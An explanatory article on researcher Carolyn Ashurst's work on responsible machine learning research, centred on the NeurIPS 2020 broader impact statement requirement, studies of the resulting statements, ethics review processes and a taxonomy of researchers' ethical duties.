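# Carolyn Ashurst on responsible research norms and NeurIPS impact statements

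## Who is Carolyn Ashurst, and what did NeurIPS ask of authors in 2020?

Carolyn Ashurst is a mathematician by training who studies how to research, build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. She works at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Much of her published work concerns a rule that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) introduced in 2020. NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The rule required everyone who submitted a paper to describe its possible effects on society, good and bad, in a section called a broader impact statement, or impact statement for short.

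Ashurst helped write advice for authors who had to comply with the rule, then a journal article on the rule's prospects and a study of the 1,898 resulting statements. She has also worked on algorithmic fairness and on ways of checking AI systems before use. She did almost all of this with co-authors, and the views in it belong to them jointly.

### Career

Ashurst holds a PhD in mathematics from the University of Bath. Her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Carolyn Ashurst*, also lists work as a data scientist and research scientist in government and finance, and a post as Senior Research Scholar at Oxford. The profile gives no dates for these jobs, but her bylines give some.

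The 2020 annual report of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) listed Ashurst at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute. A January 2021 manuscript of *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) lists her at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre to which GovAI then belonged. By November 2021 she had moved to the Turing, the affiliation she gave in *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the NeurIPS statements. Her first post there was in a programme on safe and ethical AI.

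She is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), where she leads the work on trust in AI for UK national security, according to her biography on LLRX, an online publication on legal research. CETaS aims to inform UK security policy through research on new technologies. Ashurst co-wrote *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a report that CETaS published with Imperial College London in January 2026. She also sits on advisory boards, including ones with the OECD and the FBI.

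According to both biographies, her work is motivated by the question of how to ensure that people research, develop and use AI and other digital technologies responsibly. That question covers research as well as finished products, and the NeurIPS rule applied directly to research.

### Why a conference could set such a rule

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, rather than in journals as in many other sciences. These conferences publish full papers and reject most submissions. Rivero (2020), in *AI gatekeepers are taking baby steps toward raising ethical standards*, called the major AI conferences "the gatekeepers for publishing research". In the blog post *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a reviewer counted 9,454 submissions to NeurIPS that year and 1,900 acceptances, about 20%, and described the decisions as "something of a weighted dice roll". *Experiments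 with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, a study of another leading conference, points out that publication in the top venues often has a significant effect on a researcher's career.

Conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read and judge each submission. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) and *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) set out the procedure for that year. Authors submitted papers of up to eight pages by 5 June. Each reviewer commented on four to six papers and scored them from 1 to 10, and authors then had a week to reply. An area chair, who looked after about 20 papers, led the reviewers' discussion and made a first decision with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who ran the whole process, settled the list of accepted papers in September. Review was double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors did not know each other's names.

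The impact statement requirement applied to every paper submitted to NeurIPS. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, contrast it with the ethics workshops the conference had hosted since 2018, which a busy researcher could regard as a niche interest and skip. They trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and others, who wanted peer reviewers to expect some discussion of a paper's negative consequences as well as its positive ones.

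### What the rule required

In the *Call For Papers* (2020), the NeurIPS program chairs required each paper to include a statement on its "potential broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and "future societal consequences". They asked authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit, so it took no space from the technical content. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers argued when announcing the rule that the field's growing influence obliged it to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the products its research makes possible.

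Ashurst and colleagues report that authors who believed a statement was not applicable to them could simply say so under the paper template. In its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) for authors, NeurIPS (2020) limited this exemption to work that was "very theoretical", or general enough that its authors foresaw no particular application. The second criterion is odd, since a general-purpose method may have no particular application in view because it has so many possible ones, and it could affect society more than a narrow tool would.

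The FAQ offered everyone else a few model phrases for naming a positive impact, a possible negative consequence, and what might follow if the system failed. The organisers also linked, as an example, to one published paper with a 191-word ethics section.

The organisers took some time to present the procedure consistently. When the call first appeared, Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to avoid compromising double-blind review. In the FAQ, last updated in October 2020, the organisers instructed authors to include the section in the version they submitted for review. The review form matched the FAQ, as reviewers had to answer "yes", "no" or "only partially" to whether the authors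 had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work.

### From a reviewer's flag to an ethics decision

In a separate question on the form, reviewers had to say whether the research itself raised potential ethical concerns and, if it did, briefly explain why. NeurIPS told them not to let their answer affect their score. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper could go to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

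For this purpose the program chairs appointed an ethics adviser, Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind, and recruited 22 ethics reviewers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a blog about computational complexity, reproduces the chairs' account of the process. The ethics reviewers assessed only the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four of them "because of ethical considerations", after a discussion with the original reviewers and every level of chair. They accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to rewrite the impact statement to discuss risks and remedies more clearly, and others had to change the work, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The account does not give the outcome for the other two.

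Thirteen papers out of 9,454 is about one in 730, but this is a poor measure of how many submissions were ethically troubling, because papers that reviewers found technically weak never reached the ethics pool. The organisers dropped that filter a year later, and Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, counted 265 flagged papers among 9,122 submissions. The two years are not strictly comparable, since some of those flags were mistaken and the 2021 form gave reviewers a longer list of concerns.

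### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds alone?

Published accounts disagree on whether NeurIPS could reject papers on ethical grounds. Under the call for papers, the chairs could reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The examples given were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or that have harm or injury as their main purpose. This clause and the impact statement requirement were both new, and a forum post from the time, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes them together as additions to the call. Consistent with the call, Littman told VentureBeat that final acceptance of a flagged paper also depended on a positive verdict from the ethics reviewers.

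NeurIPS said in its FAQ that a submission could not fail solely because of its broader impact section. This is consistent with the clause in the call, which concerns the research rather than the statement. A harmless theorem would not be rejected just because its impact statement was careless. The chairs could still reject a system whose main purpose is to injure people, even if it came with a long and thoughtful statement. Prunkl and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of the statement and then reporting the four rejections that followed ethics review.

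Press reports from the end of the year also say that papers could be rejected for ethical reasons. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reports that reviewers rejected four papers "on ethical grounds", and a news excerpt republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes a panel whose scrutiny could lead to rejection.

Liu and colleagues took the opposite view in 2022, writing that a paper "could not be rejected solely on ethical grounds in 2020" and that this became possible only in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the call, and harder still with the four rejections, since only papers with strong technical reviews had reached the ethics pool. They may have been thinking of the FAQ's assurance about the statement. Their claim might also hold if "solely" is read strictly, because technical reviewers took part in the final discussions and their doubts could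 have contributed to the rejections. But the program chairs, who made the decisions, gave ethical considerations as the reason.

The blogger who reproduced the chairs' account in *The Ethics Board* noted that outsiders could not tell which criteria had led to the four papers' rejection. Rejection would be legitimate if authors had breached professional ethics or relied on biased data, but the blogger saw "a fine line" between rejecting a paper for such reasons and rejecting it because one dislikes its question or findings.

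### The unofficial guide

Authors had their own concerns about the rule when it appeared. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, welcomed the rule and thought the alarm was overdone, but she told VentureBeat that her own education had given her no real vocabulary for such questions. A commenter on the forum post warned that without guidance on how to analyse social effects, authors would come up with wildly different things.

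Ashurst and six co-authors tried to fill that gap in May 2020 with *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, a few weeks before the submission deadline. GovAI's summary of the guide lists the co-authors as Markus Anderljung, Allan Dafoe, Yarin Gal, Jan Leike, Carina Prunkl and Toby Shevlane. Several of the group worked on AI governance at Oxford, while Gal was in the university's computer science department.

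The summary calls the guide "unofficial" and describes it as suggestions to "help maximize the chances of success" of the new requirement. The long-term hope was that practice at assessing impact might make machine learning researchers more expert in the governance of technology and help them build links with policymakers and researchers in other fields. The guide also included example impact statements that its authors had written for already published NeurIPS papers. These may have been the most useful part for readers who had never seen an impact statement.

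In its annual report for 2020, GovAI reported more than 14,000 views of the guide and compared this with the roughly 12,000 abstracts the conference had received. (Authors had to register an abstract a week before the full paper, and many never sent the paper.) The comparison shows that the guide reached a large audience for its subject, but not how many authors followed the advice, because one person can view a page several times and many viewers may have had no paper to submit.

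NeurIPS recommended outside guidance to authors who asked how to write the section, namely texts by Hecht and his colleagues and a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The FAQ does not give the post's title, but it was most likely Ashurst's guide. In a later study, Ashurst and her colleagues described the official guidance as "very limited" and listed the guide and Hecht's text as the more detailed unofficial alternatives. Ashurst was assessing her own guide, but the FAQ offers only a few model phrases, which supports her description.

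ACM IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, later listed the guide first among the additional resources it recommends to authors who want to reflect on the social consequences of their work. Unlike NeurIPS, IUI made this reflection optional and promised that reviewers would not hold its absence against a paper.

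## Did impact statements do what Ashurst and her co-authors hoped?

The evidence suggests that impact statements only partly did what Ashurst and her co-authors hoped. Most authors wrote a statement, and a few wrote long, careful ones, but the typical statement was a short paragraph that emphasized benefits. Studies of the statements could not establish whether writing them changed anyone's research.

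In a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Prunkl and colleagues set out what the rule might achieve and how it might backfire. Five of the six authors, including Ashurst, had also written the unofficial guide, but the group called the rule's success "by no means guaranteed" and left open whether other measures might be more effective.

### How the rule compared with older forms of oversight

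The article compares the NeurIPS rule with three existing practices: review by an institutional review board (IRB), ethics checks at some computing conferences, and impact sections in grant applications. An IRB is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. In the comparison below, "narrow" impacts come from carrying out the research, while "broad" impacts include the effects of later uses.

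| Mechanism | Research covered | Impacts | Positive or negative | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS rule | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| IRBs | Human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Other computing conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funders | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

IRB members have a fairly narrow task. They judge how a project may affect its participants, while the researchers can still change the design. Even so, Prunkl and colleagues cite a series of studies in which boards' decisions varied widely.

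Conferences have also struggled with narrow impacts. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people, without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published it with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that oversight suffers when a community has not yet agreed on norms.

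Funders consider broad impacts. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges applications on "broader impacts" as well as intellectual merit. But funders' criteria usually refer to public benefit and the needs of society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

One funder did ask about harms directly. In *Responsible Innovation*, Owen and Goldberg (2010) studied a trial by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Applicants for grants in nanoscience for carbon capture had to submit a risk register listing their project's possible effects on health, the environment and society, and the risk attached to each. According to a workshop summary from EPSRC (2010), peer reviewers examined the registers and the funding panel used them as a secondary criterion, so applicants had some reason to take the task seriously. They still filled in the registers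 cautiously. Most of the risks they listed concerned the health of researchers handling nanoparticles. They identified few environmental effects and no future effects on society.

According to Prunkl and colleagues, applicants later said in interviews that they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Delegates at the EPSRC workshop agreed that impacts should be assessed for a whole research programme, not a single project, which fits poorly with a rule that applies to single papers.

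NeurIPS asked about broad impacts, as the funders did, but asked late, as the other conferences did. Authors therefore had to answer the harder question, about downstream consequences, after they had finished the work. Their answers could still change the text of the paper or their next project, but could hardly change the research they were submitting.

### Four hopes and six fears

Prunkl and colleagues grouped the possible benefits under anticipation, action, reflection and awareness, and coordination. These headings closely resemble those in EPSRC's framework for responsible research.

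Anticipation means identifying applications and technical risks early. Researchers know their own methods well, and an early warning would give regulators, who tend to lag behind new technology, more time to respond. Action means responding to those findings. Researchers might look for a fix or change direction, and policymakers might legislate before the harm occurs. The group also hoped that the reflection and awareness involved in writing statements would eventually produce a generation of researchers who steer their work towards benefiting society. Coordination would benefit because a large body of statements would show where researchers agree and disagree about risks, and might lead them to work with experts in other fields.

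The group also feared six bad outcomes. Statements might be of poor quality, for example uninformative, biased or too speculative. The rule might trivialise ethics by implying that computer scientists can foresee social consequences without training in the relevant disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues compared this to asking ethicists to include a statement on whether computers can feasibly implement a concept such as fairness. Researchers who found the task a burden might resent responsible research in general. Over-optimistic statements might give readers a false sense of security. The rule could also give the unintended impression that individual authors are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is something to add at the end. Finally, the research community might become polarised.

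The group made these predictions partly in hindsight. It finished the manuscript after the conference, when its members already knew some referees had complained on social media about the quality of the statements.

The article traces the fears to several causes. Machine learning methods are general-purpose, so even specialists struggle to foresee how people will use them. NeurIPS had explained little about what the statements were for or how reviewers would assess them, and no established model of a good one existed. If the statement hardly affects acceptance, an author close to a deadline will also tend to spend spare time on the paper itself. Researchers are under pressure to stress the benefits of their work, particularly if their employer has commercial interests to protect, and motivated reasoning can lead them to play down risks without noticing.

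The proposed remedies cover transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation. Organisers should explain the statements' purpose, their expected length and the standards reviewers apply. Authors need examples, training and access to ethics experts, although overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate. Conferences could reward effort by making the statements part of peer review, involving outside experts, awarding prizes and encouraging authors to cite good statements. The community should then debate the rule in public, using data on statement quality, institutional influence and researchers' attitudes.

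### What the 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst later supplied some of that data with Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier. They downloaded the accepted papers from the NeurIPS 2020 website, converted the PDFs to a machine-readable format and extracted the impact statements. They dropped one paper that later disappeared from the site, which left 1,898. They labelled each statement with the authors' names, institutions and locations, whether each institution was academic or industrial, and the subject area the authors chose on submission. They released the dataset and code. The dataset does not cover the roughly 7,500 submissions that NeurIPS did not accept.

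The team then looked for authors who had opted out by writing that a statement was not applicable. They treated everything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements, labelling 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs. They found 74 cases ambiguous, such as authors who implied that a statement was not applicable and then mentioned real-world applications, and they counted 45 of these as opt-outs. This judgement makes little difference, since the opt-out rate would be 7% if all 74 were real attempts and 11% if all were opt-outs. The 60-word threshold is a bigger weakness, because an author who spent 61 words explaining why no statement was necessary would count as having written one.

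Opt-out rates ranged from 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation to 2% in applications and 1% in social aspects of machine learning. So three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work.

The mean length of the impact statements was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest consisted only of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. That statement raises the average for the 35 papers on natural language processing from 223 words to 340. Statements in computer vision papers averaged only 166 words, although face recognition and other surveillance tools depend on that field.

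The organisers' guidance may have influenced what authors wrote. The one example NeurIPS linked to was only slightly longer than the average statement, and some authors closely followed the four bullet points in the paper template.

The statements also came from a concentrated group of institutions. About two-thirds of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a North American institution, compared with 29% for Europe and 29% for Asia (the published table lists Asia's 551 papers as 27%). Only three papers had an African affiliation. Google-affiliated authors appeared on 13% of all papers, and about a third of papers had both academic and industrial affiliations, so the incentives of a few companies could affect a large share of the statements.

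To compare positive and negative content, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding negated positive words. The average statement had 4.6 positive synonyms and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" also outnumbered those of "limitation", 1.3 to 0.6.

The team called these counts "a crude proxy". A statement that a method could help in healthcare probably describes a benefit, but it may contain no synonym of "positive". A promise to reduce negative effects describes a benefit too, but it contains a negative word. Length is also a poor measure of quality, since a short paragraph about one plausible misuse can be more informative than a page of generalities.

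In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed the themes in a sample of 300 statements. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (how well people can understand how a model works) each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%. Some authors left out negative impacts, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly, which is consistent with the word counts. Others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. The researchers also pointed out that the rule did not require authors to consult the public or the communities most likely to be harmed.

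### How authors approached the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers anonymously online about the impact statement requirement. Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted to NeurIPS, and 31 of those had written the statement without help from anyone other than their co-authors. Most spent less than two hours on it, and Ashurst and colleagues add that just under half spent less than one hour. Almost half said it was not challenging.

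This may be because many authors saw little at stake. More than three-quarters of the submitters believed the statements had not affected decisions on papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Some resented the task, and one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the thinking it required was the most valuable part. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements.

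The survey is small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it. It is still the best evidence on what the authors were doing, which can't be determined from word counts.

### Which hopes and fears the evidence supports

Ashurst and colleagues sorted their findings into the categories from the 2021 article. Among the hoped-for benefits, they found some evidence of reflection and coordination.

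As evidence that the statements prompted reflection, Ashurst and her co-authors pointed out that 90% of papers included one, even though researchers could have tried to opt out. This is weak evidence, because the section was mandatory and a researcher can write a paragraph in a few minutes. The survey respondents who valued the exercise are better evidence, though there were few of them. The GPT-3 paper is a clear example of serious work, and some of its authors contributed mainly by analysing ethical issues. But nobody knows how much of that analysis OpenAI would have published without the requirement.

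The statements provided evidence for coordination by showing which risks the field already recognised, such as privacy and bias, and so which it neglected. There was less evidence of the hoped-for contact with other disciplines. Only about six of the 37 submitters surveyed had outside help, which had distinguished the better applicants in the EPSRC trial.

There was also evidence for two of the fears. Short statements and missing harms are evidence of poor quality. They may also be evidence of trivialised ethics, although a short statement can be reasonable for an abstract theorem. Ashurst and colleagues thought surveys and public discussion would be better ways to detect negative attitudes and polarisation. A false sense of security would be harder still to detect in this dataset, because it concerns the people who read the statements.

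Anticipation and action are also impractical to measure. Someone would have to follow the uses of a method for years to find out whether its authors anticipated the right consequences, and examine what those authors worked on next to find out whether they acted.

Ashurst and colleagues argued that one year was too short to judge the rule's potential. Authors had little warning, limited guidance and few examples, and they interpreted the task very differently. Some wrote only about benefits, perhaps because they had grant applications in mind. Others considered only immediate impacts, or discussed reproducibility instead. Good practice could have developed over several years, but NeurIPS replaced the mandatory section with a checklist in 2021. More years would still not have provided a comparison group, because every author faced the same rule. A commenter on a later blog post suggested exempting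 a random half of NeurIPS papers and checking a year later whether the exempt papers' effects seemed any worse.

### What happened after 2020

The change of rule gave a rough indication of how many authors would discuss societal impacts without being required to. Liu and colleagues found such discussions in 768 papers from NeurIPS 2021, or 32.9%. The two years are not fully comparable, because the 2021 guidance concentrated on negative impacts and the discussion now counted towards the page limit. Liu and colleagues also searched for set phrases such as "societal impact" and checked only a dozen of the 1,566 papers that had none, so they may have missed some discussions. Even so, the fall from 90% to about a third suggests that many authors in 2020 wrote a statement mainly because they had to.

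Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 26 of them, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five, they put one into practice. Many authors passed responsibility to the people who would apply the method, to their subfield as a whole or to future research.

Jessica Hullman, who worked on both this study and the one of 300 statements, described many NeurIPS statements as "fairly vacuous" in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Hullman doubted that authors had the training or the incentive to do better, and proposed that they discuss impacts alongside related work and cite existing critical research. This would build on a skill they already have and resembles the citation incentive in the 2021 article. The commenter who suggested the random trial objected that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to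 paper, and added that empty statements at worst waste time.

More recent statements have similar weaknesses. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, looked at 133 papers from the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, which offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 papers used it, and their statements had a mean length of 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. Eight of the 37 did not discuss the ethical implications of the work, and six of those eight only reported IRB approval. Making statements mandatory seems to produce more of them without making them more thoughtful. A conference on musical interfaces required them, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers complied, but many authors stuck to the wording of the guidelines and few went beyond topics such as funding and recruitment.

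Barnett and colleagues also found a pattern consistent with the fear of institutional pressure. Thirteen of the 29 substantive statements from the music conference mentioned copyright infringement. The researchers compared these statements with 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had an industry author. Thirteen of the 25 had an ethics statement, and only two mentioned copyright infringement. Companies may be wary of the subject, but the prominent papers span five years, and some could predate much of the concern about it.

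The closest evidence on whether authors acted on ethical concerns comes from reviewers' ethics flags, not impact statements. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes all its submissions and reviews public. They found 2,498 flagged papers and located later public versions of 446 that had been rejected or withdrawn. The papers' authors made no visible change related to the concern in 217 cases and mainly changed the wording in another 153. They changed the methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying data or adding safety evaluations.

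Some of those 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag, but the method also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. This makes an earlier finding less encouraging. Liu and colleagues had found that authors who replied to ethics reviewers in 2021 were open to at least some of their suggestions.

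A flag puts more pressure on authors than a statement they write themselves, because it comes from someone with a say in whether the paper is accepted. If flags seldom change a project, a statement written at the same late stage is unlikely to do so more often. A statement could still influence what a researcher studies next, which was the longer-term hope in the 2021 article. Nishi and colleagues did not look at this, because they followed the same projects from one submission to another and not what the researchers did afterwards.

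## Which ethical duties do researchers have, and who should enforce them?

NeurIPS began requiring impact statements before machine learning researchers had agreed on what they owe to society, or on who should hold them to it. Ashurst's work on these two questions grew partly out of a workshop she helped run at the conference on 12 December 2020. She organised it with Solon Barocas of Microsoft, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

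In the workshop's abstract, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) asked how concern about harm should affect the way researchers choose topics, carry out studies, judge each other's work and publish results. Panels took up most of the day. In a report with the same title, Campbell (2021) explained that people had already argued about impact statements on social media, which is a poor place for productive disagreement.

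The panel on peer review included Iason Gabriel, the conference's ethics adviser, and Brent Hecht, whose 2018 proposal had anticipated the rule. Other panels discussed predictive policing, the release of language models and how to anticipate risks. The organisers invited people from a research funder, a journal publisher, a technology company and a university to the last of these to discuss what each part of the research system should do, according to the NeurIPS workshop site (2020).

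The workshop had some influence on the decision to replace the mandatory statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), listed the workshop as a source, along with a survey of authors and similar efforts in other fields. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, but they didn't trace any particular idea to the workshop, so how much it contributed is unclear. The committee that wrote the conference's first public ethics guidelines also drew on the workshop. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) added that they were responding to requests for more structure, including the one in the 2021 article by Prunkl, Ashurst and others.

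### Ten components of ethical research

In June 2022, four of the five organisers published *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022). The paper divides researchers' duties into three categories with ten components, and lists the bodies that could act on each category.

| Category | Components | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Research integrity | Avoiding fraud and misrepresentation; reproducibility and replicability; addressing assumptions and limitations | Research institutions, conferences and journals |
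| Harms from the research process | Duties to research subjects; treatment of workers; effects on non-participants; proper use of data and other assets | Legislators, institutions, funders, conferences and journals |
| Downstream consequences | Choice of research questions; ongoing attention to later effects; mitigation of those effects | Institutions, funders, conferences and journals; regulators and industry after deployment |

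Suppose a university team collects photographs of faces from the web, pays people online to label them, and publishes the result as a dataset for training face recognition systems.

Research integrity requires the team to report accuracy honestly and not to pick flattering examples. Others should be able to rerun the team's tests with the same data and code (reproducibility), and a study with new data should reach the same finding (replicability). If most of the photographs show light-skinned adults, the team should disclose this, because its results may not hold for anyone else.

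The research process could harm several groups. The people in the photographs never agreed to take part, and researchers disagree about whether studies of existing data count as human subjects research. The labellers may earn little and see disturbing images. Once the dataset is public, offensive labels could hurt people with no connection to the project. The team also needs a legal right to use the photographs.

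Even if the team did all this well, a government could still use the dataset to track protesters. The team should consider this downstream consequence before deciding to build the dataset. Later, the team could measure error rates separately for different groups or restrict who can download the data.

A change that helps in one category can cause harm in another. Adding photographs of an under-represented group would make the accuracy figures more reliable, but it would also mean collecting more faces without consent and might make the group easier to monitor.

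### Why keep the categories apart?

Trade-offs like this are one reason Ashurst and colleagues wanted to separate the categories. They point out that protecting the privacy of research subjects can enable research that later intrudes on other people. For instance, a hospital might share records it would otherwise withhold if a technique hid patients' identities. Researchers could then build a model that infers illnesses from everyday behaviour, and a company could apply it to people who were never in the study. A committee concerned only with the patients would have no reason to object to the research.

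They also argued that vague rules are hard to follow and evaluate. For example, some authors used the 2020 impact statement to discuss reproducibility, which belongs under research integrity. Without a clear aim for the statement, it is difficult to decide whether those authors complied.

Ashurst and her co-authors acknowledged that the components overlap and that the list is probably incomplete. Energy use, for example, is a harm of the research process when a team trains a model and a downstream consequence when companies run it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* asks for an ethics statement when a paper involves identifying people, as the face dataset would. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a commentary Ashurst co-wrote, explains that the journal saw downstream harm as partly inseparable from how researchers conduct the work.

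### Who can act, and where are the gaps?

The scientific community is mainly responsible for research integrity. Conferences can require authors to share code, check claims through peer review and ban people who commit fraud. Universities can train researchers and protect whistle-blowers.

Harms from the research process also affect people outside that community, so the law has a larger role. Legislators can protect workers and personal data, and set safety standards for experiments such as testing driverless cars on public roads. Funders can withhold money from institutions that break the rules. Conferences could make authors disclose what they paid their labellers, or could set a minimum wage for labelling.

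Responsibility for downstream consequences is the least settled of researchers' duties, because the harm usually depends on what somebody else does later. Funders can refuse a project, and conferences can ask for an impact statement or reject a paper. After deployment, laws and industry rules matter more.

Ashurst and colleagues found gaps in all three categories. They considered the safeguards for research integrity well developed, "at least in theory", but criticised the field's reliance on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. A small improvement on a benchmark may only show that a method suits one dataset. They also questioned whether ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are enough when private firms control so much of the field's money and computing power.

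Within the research process, IRBs protect participants fairly well but do not cover all research that uses people's data. Data workers and bystanders have even less protection. The group recommended that research organisations and publishers review their policies on these people, and on disclosing how much computing power a project uses.

They proposed that a researcher's responsibility for downstream consequences might grow with the novelty of the work and its closeness to real use. They warned against making researchers compensate for a lack of laws on deployed systems. But their main recommendation was that the community "continue to reflect on best practice", which leaves open the question of enforcement for downstream consequences, where enforcement is hardest.

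### When should researchers hold work back?

Publication norms are shared expectations about whether, when and how researchers release results, code and models. A well-known norm in computer security is that someone who discovers a flaw should warn those at risk and give them time to fix it before publishing.

As an example from AI, Ashurst and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially limit access to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, to people it expected not to misuse the model. The company feared that others would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in large quantities. OpenAI made the decision itself and announced it on its blog, so conference reviewers had no say.

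Two years later, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations on responsible publication. Ashurst had a minor part in it and is thanked in the acknowledgements, among many others, for "feedback and insights". The acknowledgements credit Campbell with leading the project and the writing, and Lancaster University's repository lists Lindley and Campbell (2021) as the authors. The report cites the article by Prunkl, Ashurst and others several times and endorses its call for guidance and example statements.

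According to the report, individual researchers should disclose more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power used, and make such discussion normal. Research leaders should review consequences earlier and commend people who identify risks. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors engage with consequences, and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full.

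If reviewers rejected papers for the risks their authors listed, authors would learn to list only mild ones. The Partnership on AI therefore wanted reviewers to reward thorough discussion of risks, and a separate panel from several disciplines to assess the danger itself. For a risky paper, the panel could suggest removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

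These measures have drawbacks. Openness lets other researchers find and fix problems, and the report recommends restrictions only in rare cases. A company can also claim to be withholding a model for safety when it is protecting a product, and outsiders can't easily tell. Biology has more experience with such measures, but its record is mixed. The US advisory board on biosecurity once recommended removing parts of a study, then reversed its decision after the researchers revised the manuscript.

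### Review before funding or before publication?

Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, applicants for certain grants describe the risks their project poses to society, and how its design will reduce them, before they receive funding. A panel then reviews their statements. According to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), researchers should consider such risks before they settle on their data, models and methods.

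Funders have more influence than conferences because they can review research before it starts. A funding panel could require the face recognition team to get consent before collecting any photographs, while a conference reviewer could only ask the team to discuss the lack of consent or withdraw the data. But a funding panel has to assess a plan, and the most worrying result may be one that nobody expected. The panel also has no power over researchers who don't need the grant, including most of those at large companies, whereas a conference can review anyone who submits a paper.

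Early review can also be shallow. In the British nanoscience trial, applicants considered risks before their projects began but still listed mainly laboratory hazards. Using both early and later review seems better than choosing one, because early review can influence a project's design and later review can check its results.

### Conference rules since 2021

The 2021 checklist covered all three categories of the later taxonomy. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions about limitations, code, research ethics and negative societal impacts. Beygelzimer and colleagues built it into the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward frankness. The chairs also raised the page limit from eight to nine to leave room for discussing harms.

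Ethics reviewers could comment on a flagged paper but not reject it. The program chairs kept that power for extreme cases. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), who chaired that year's ethics review, wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that its purpose was to improve authors' and reviewers' awareness and conduct.

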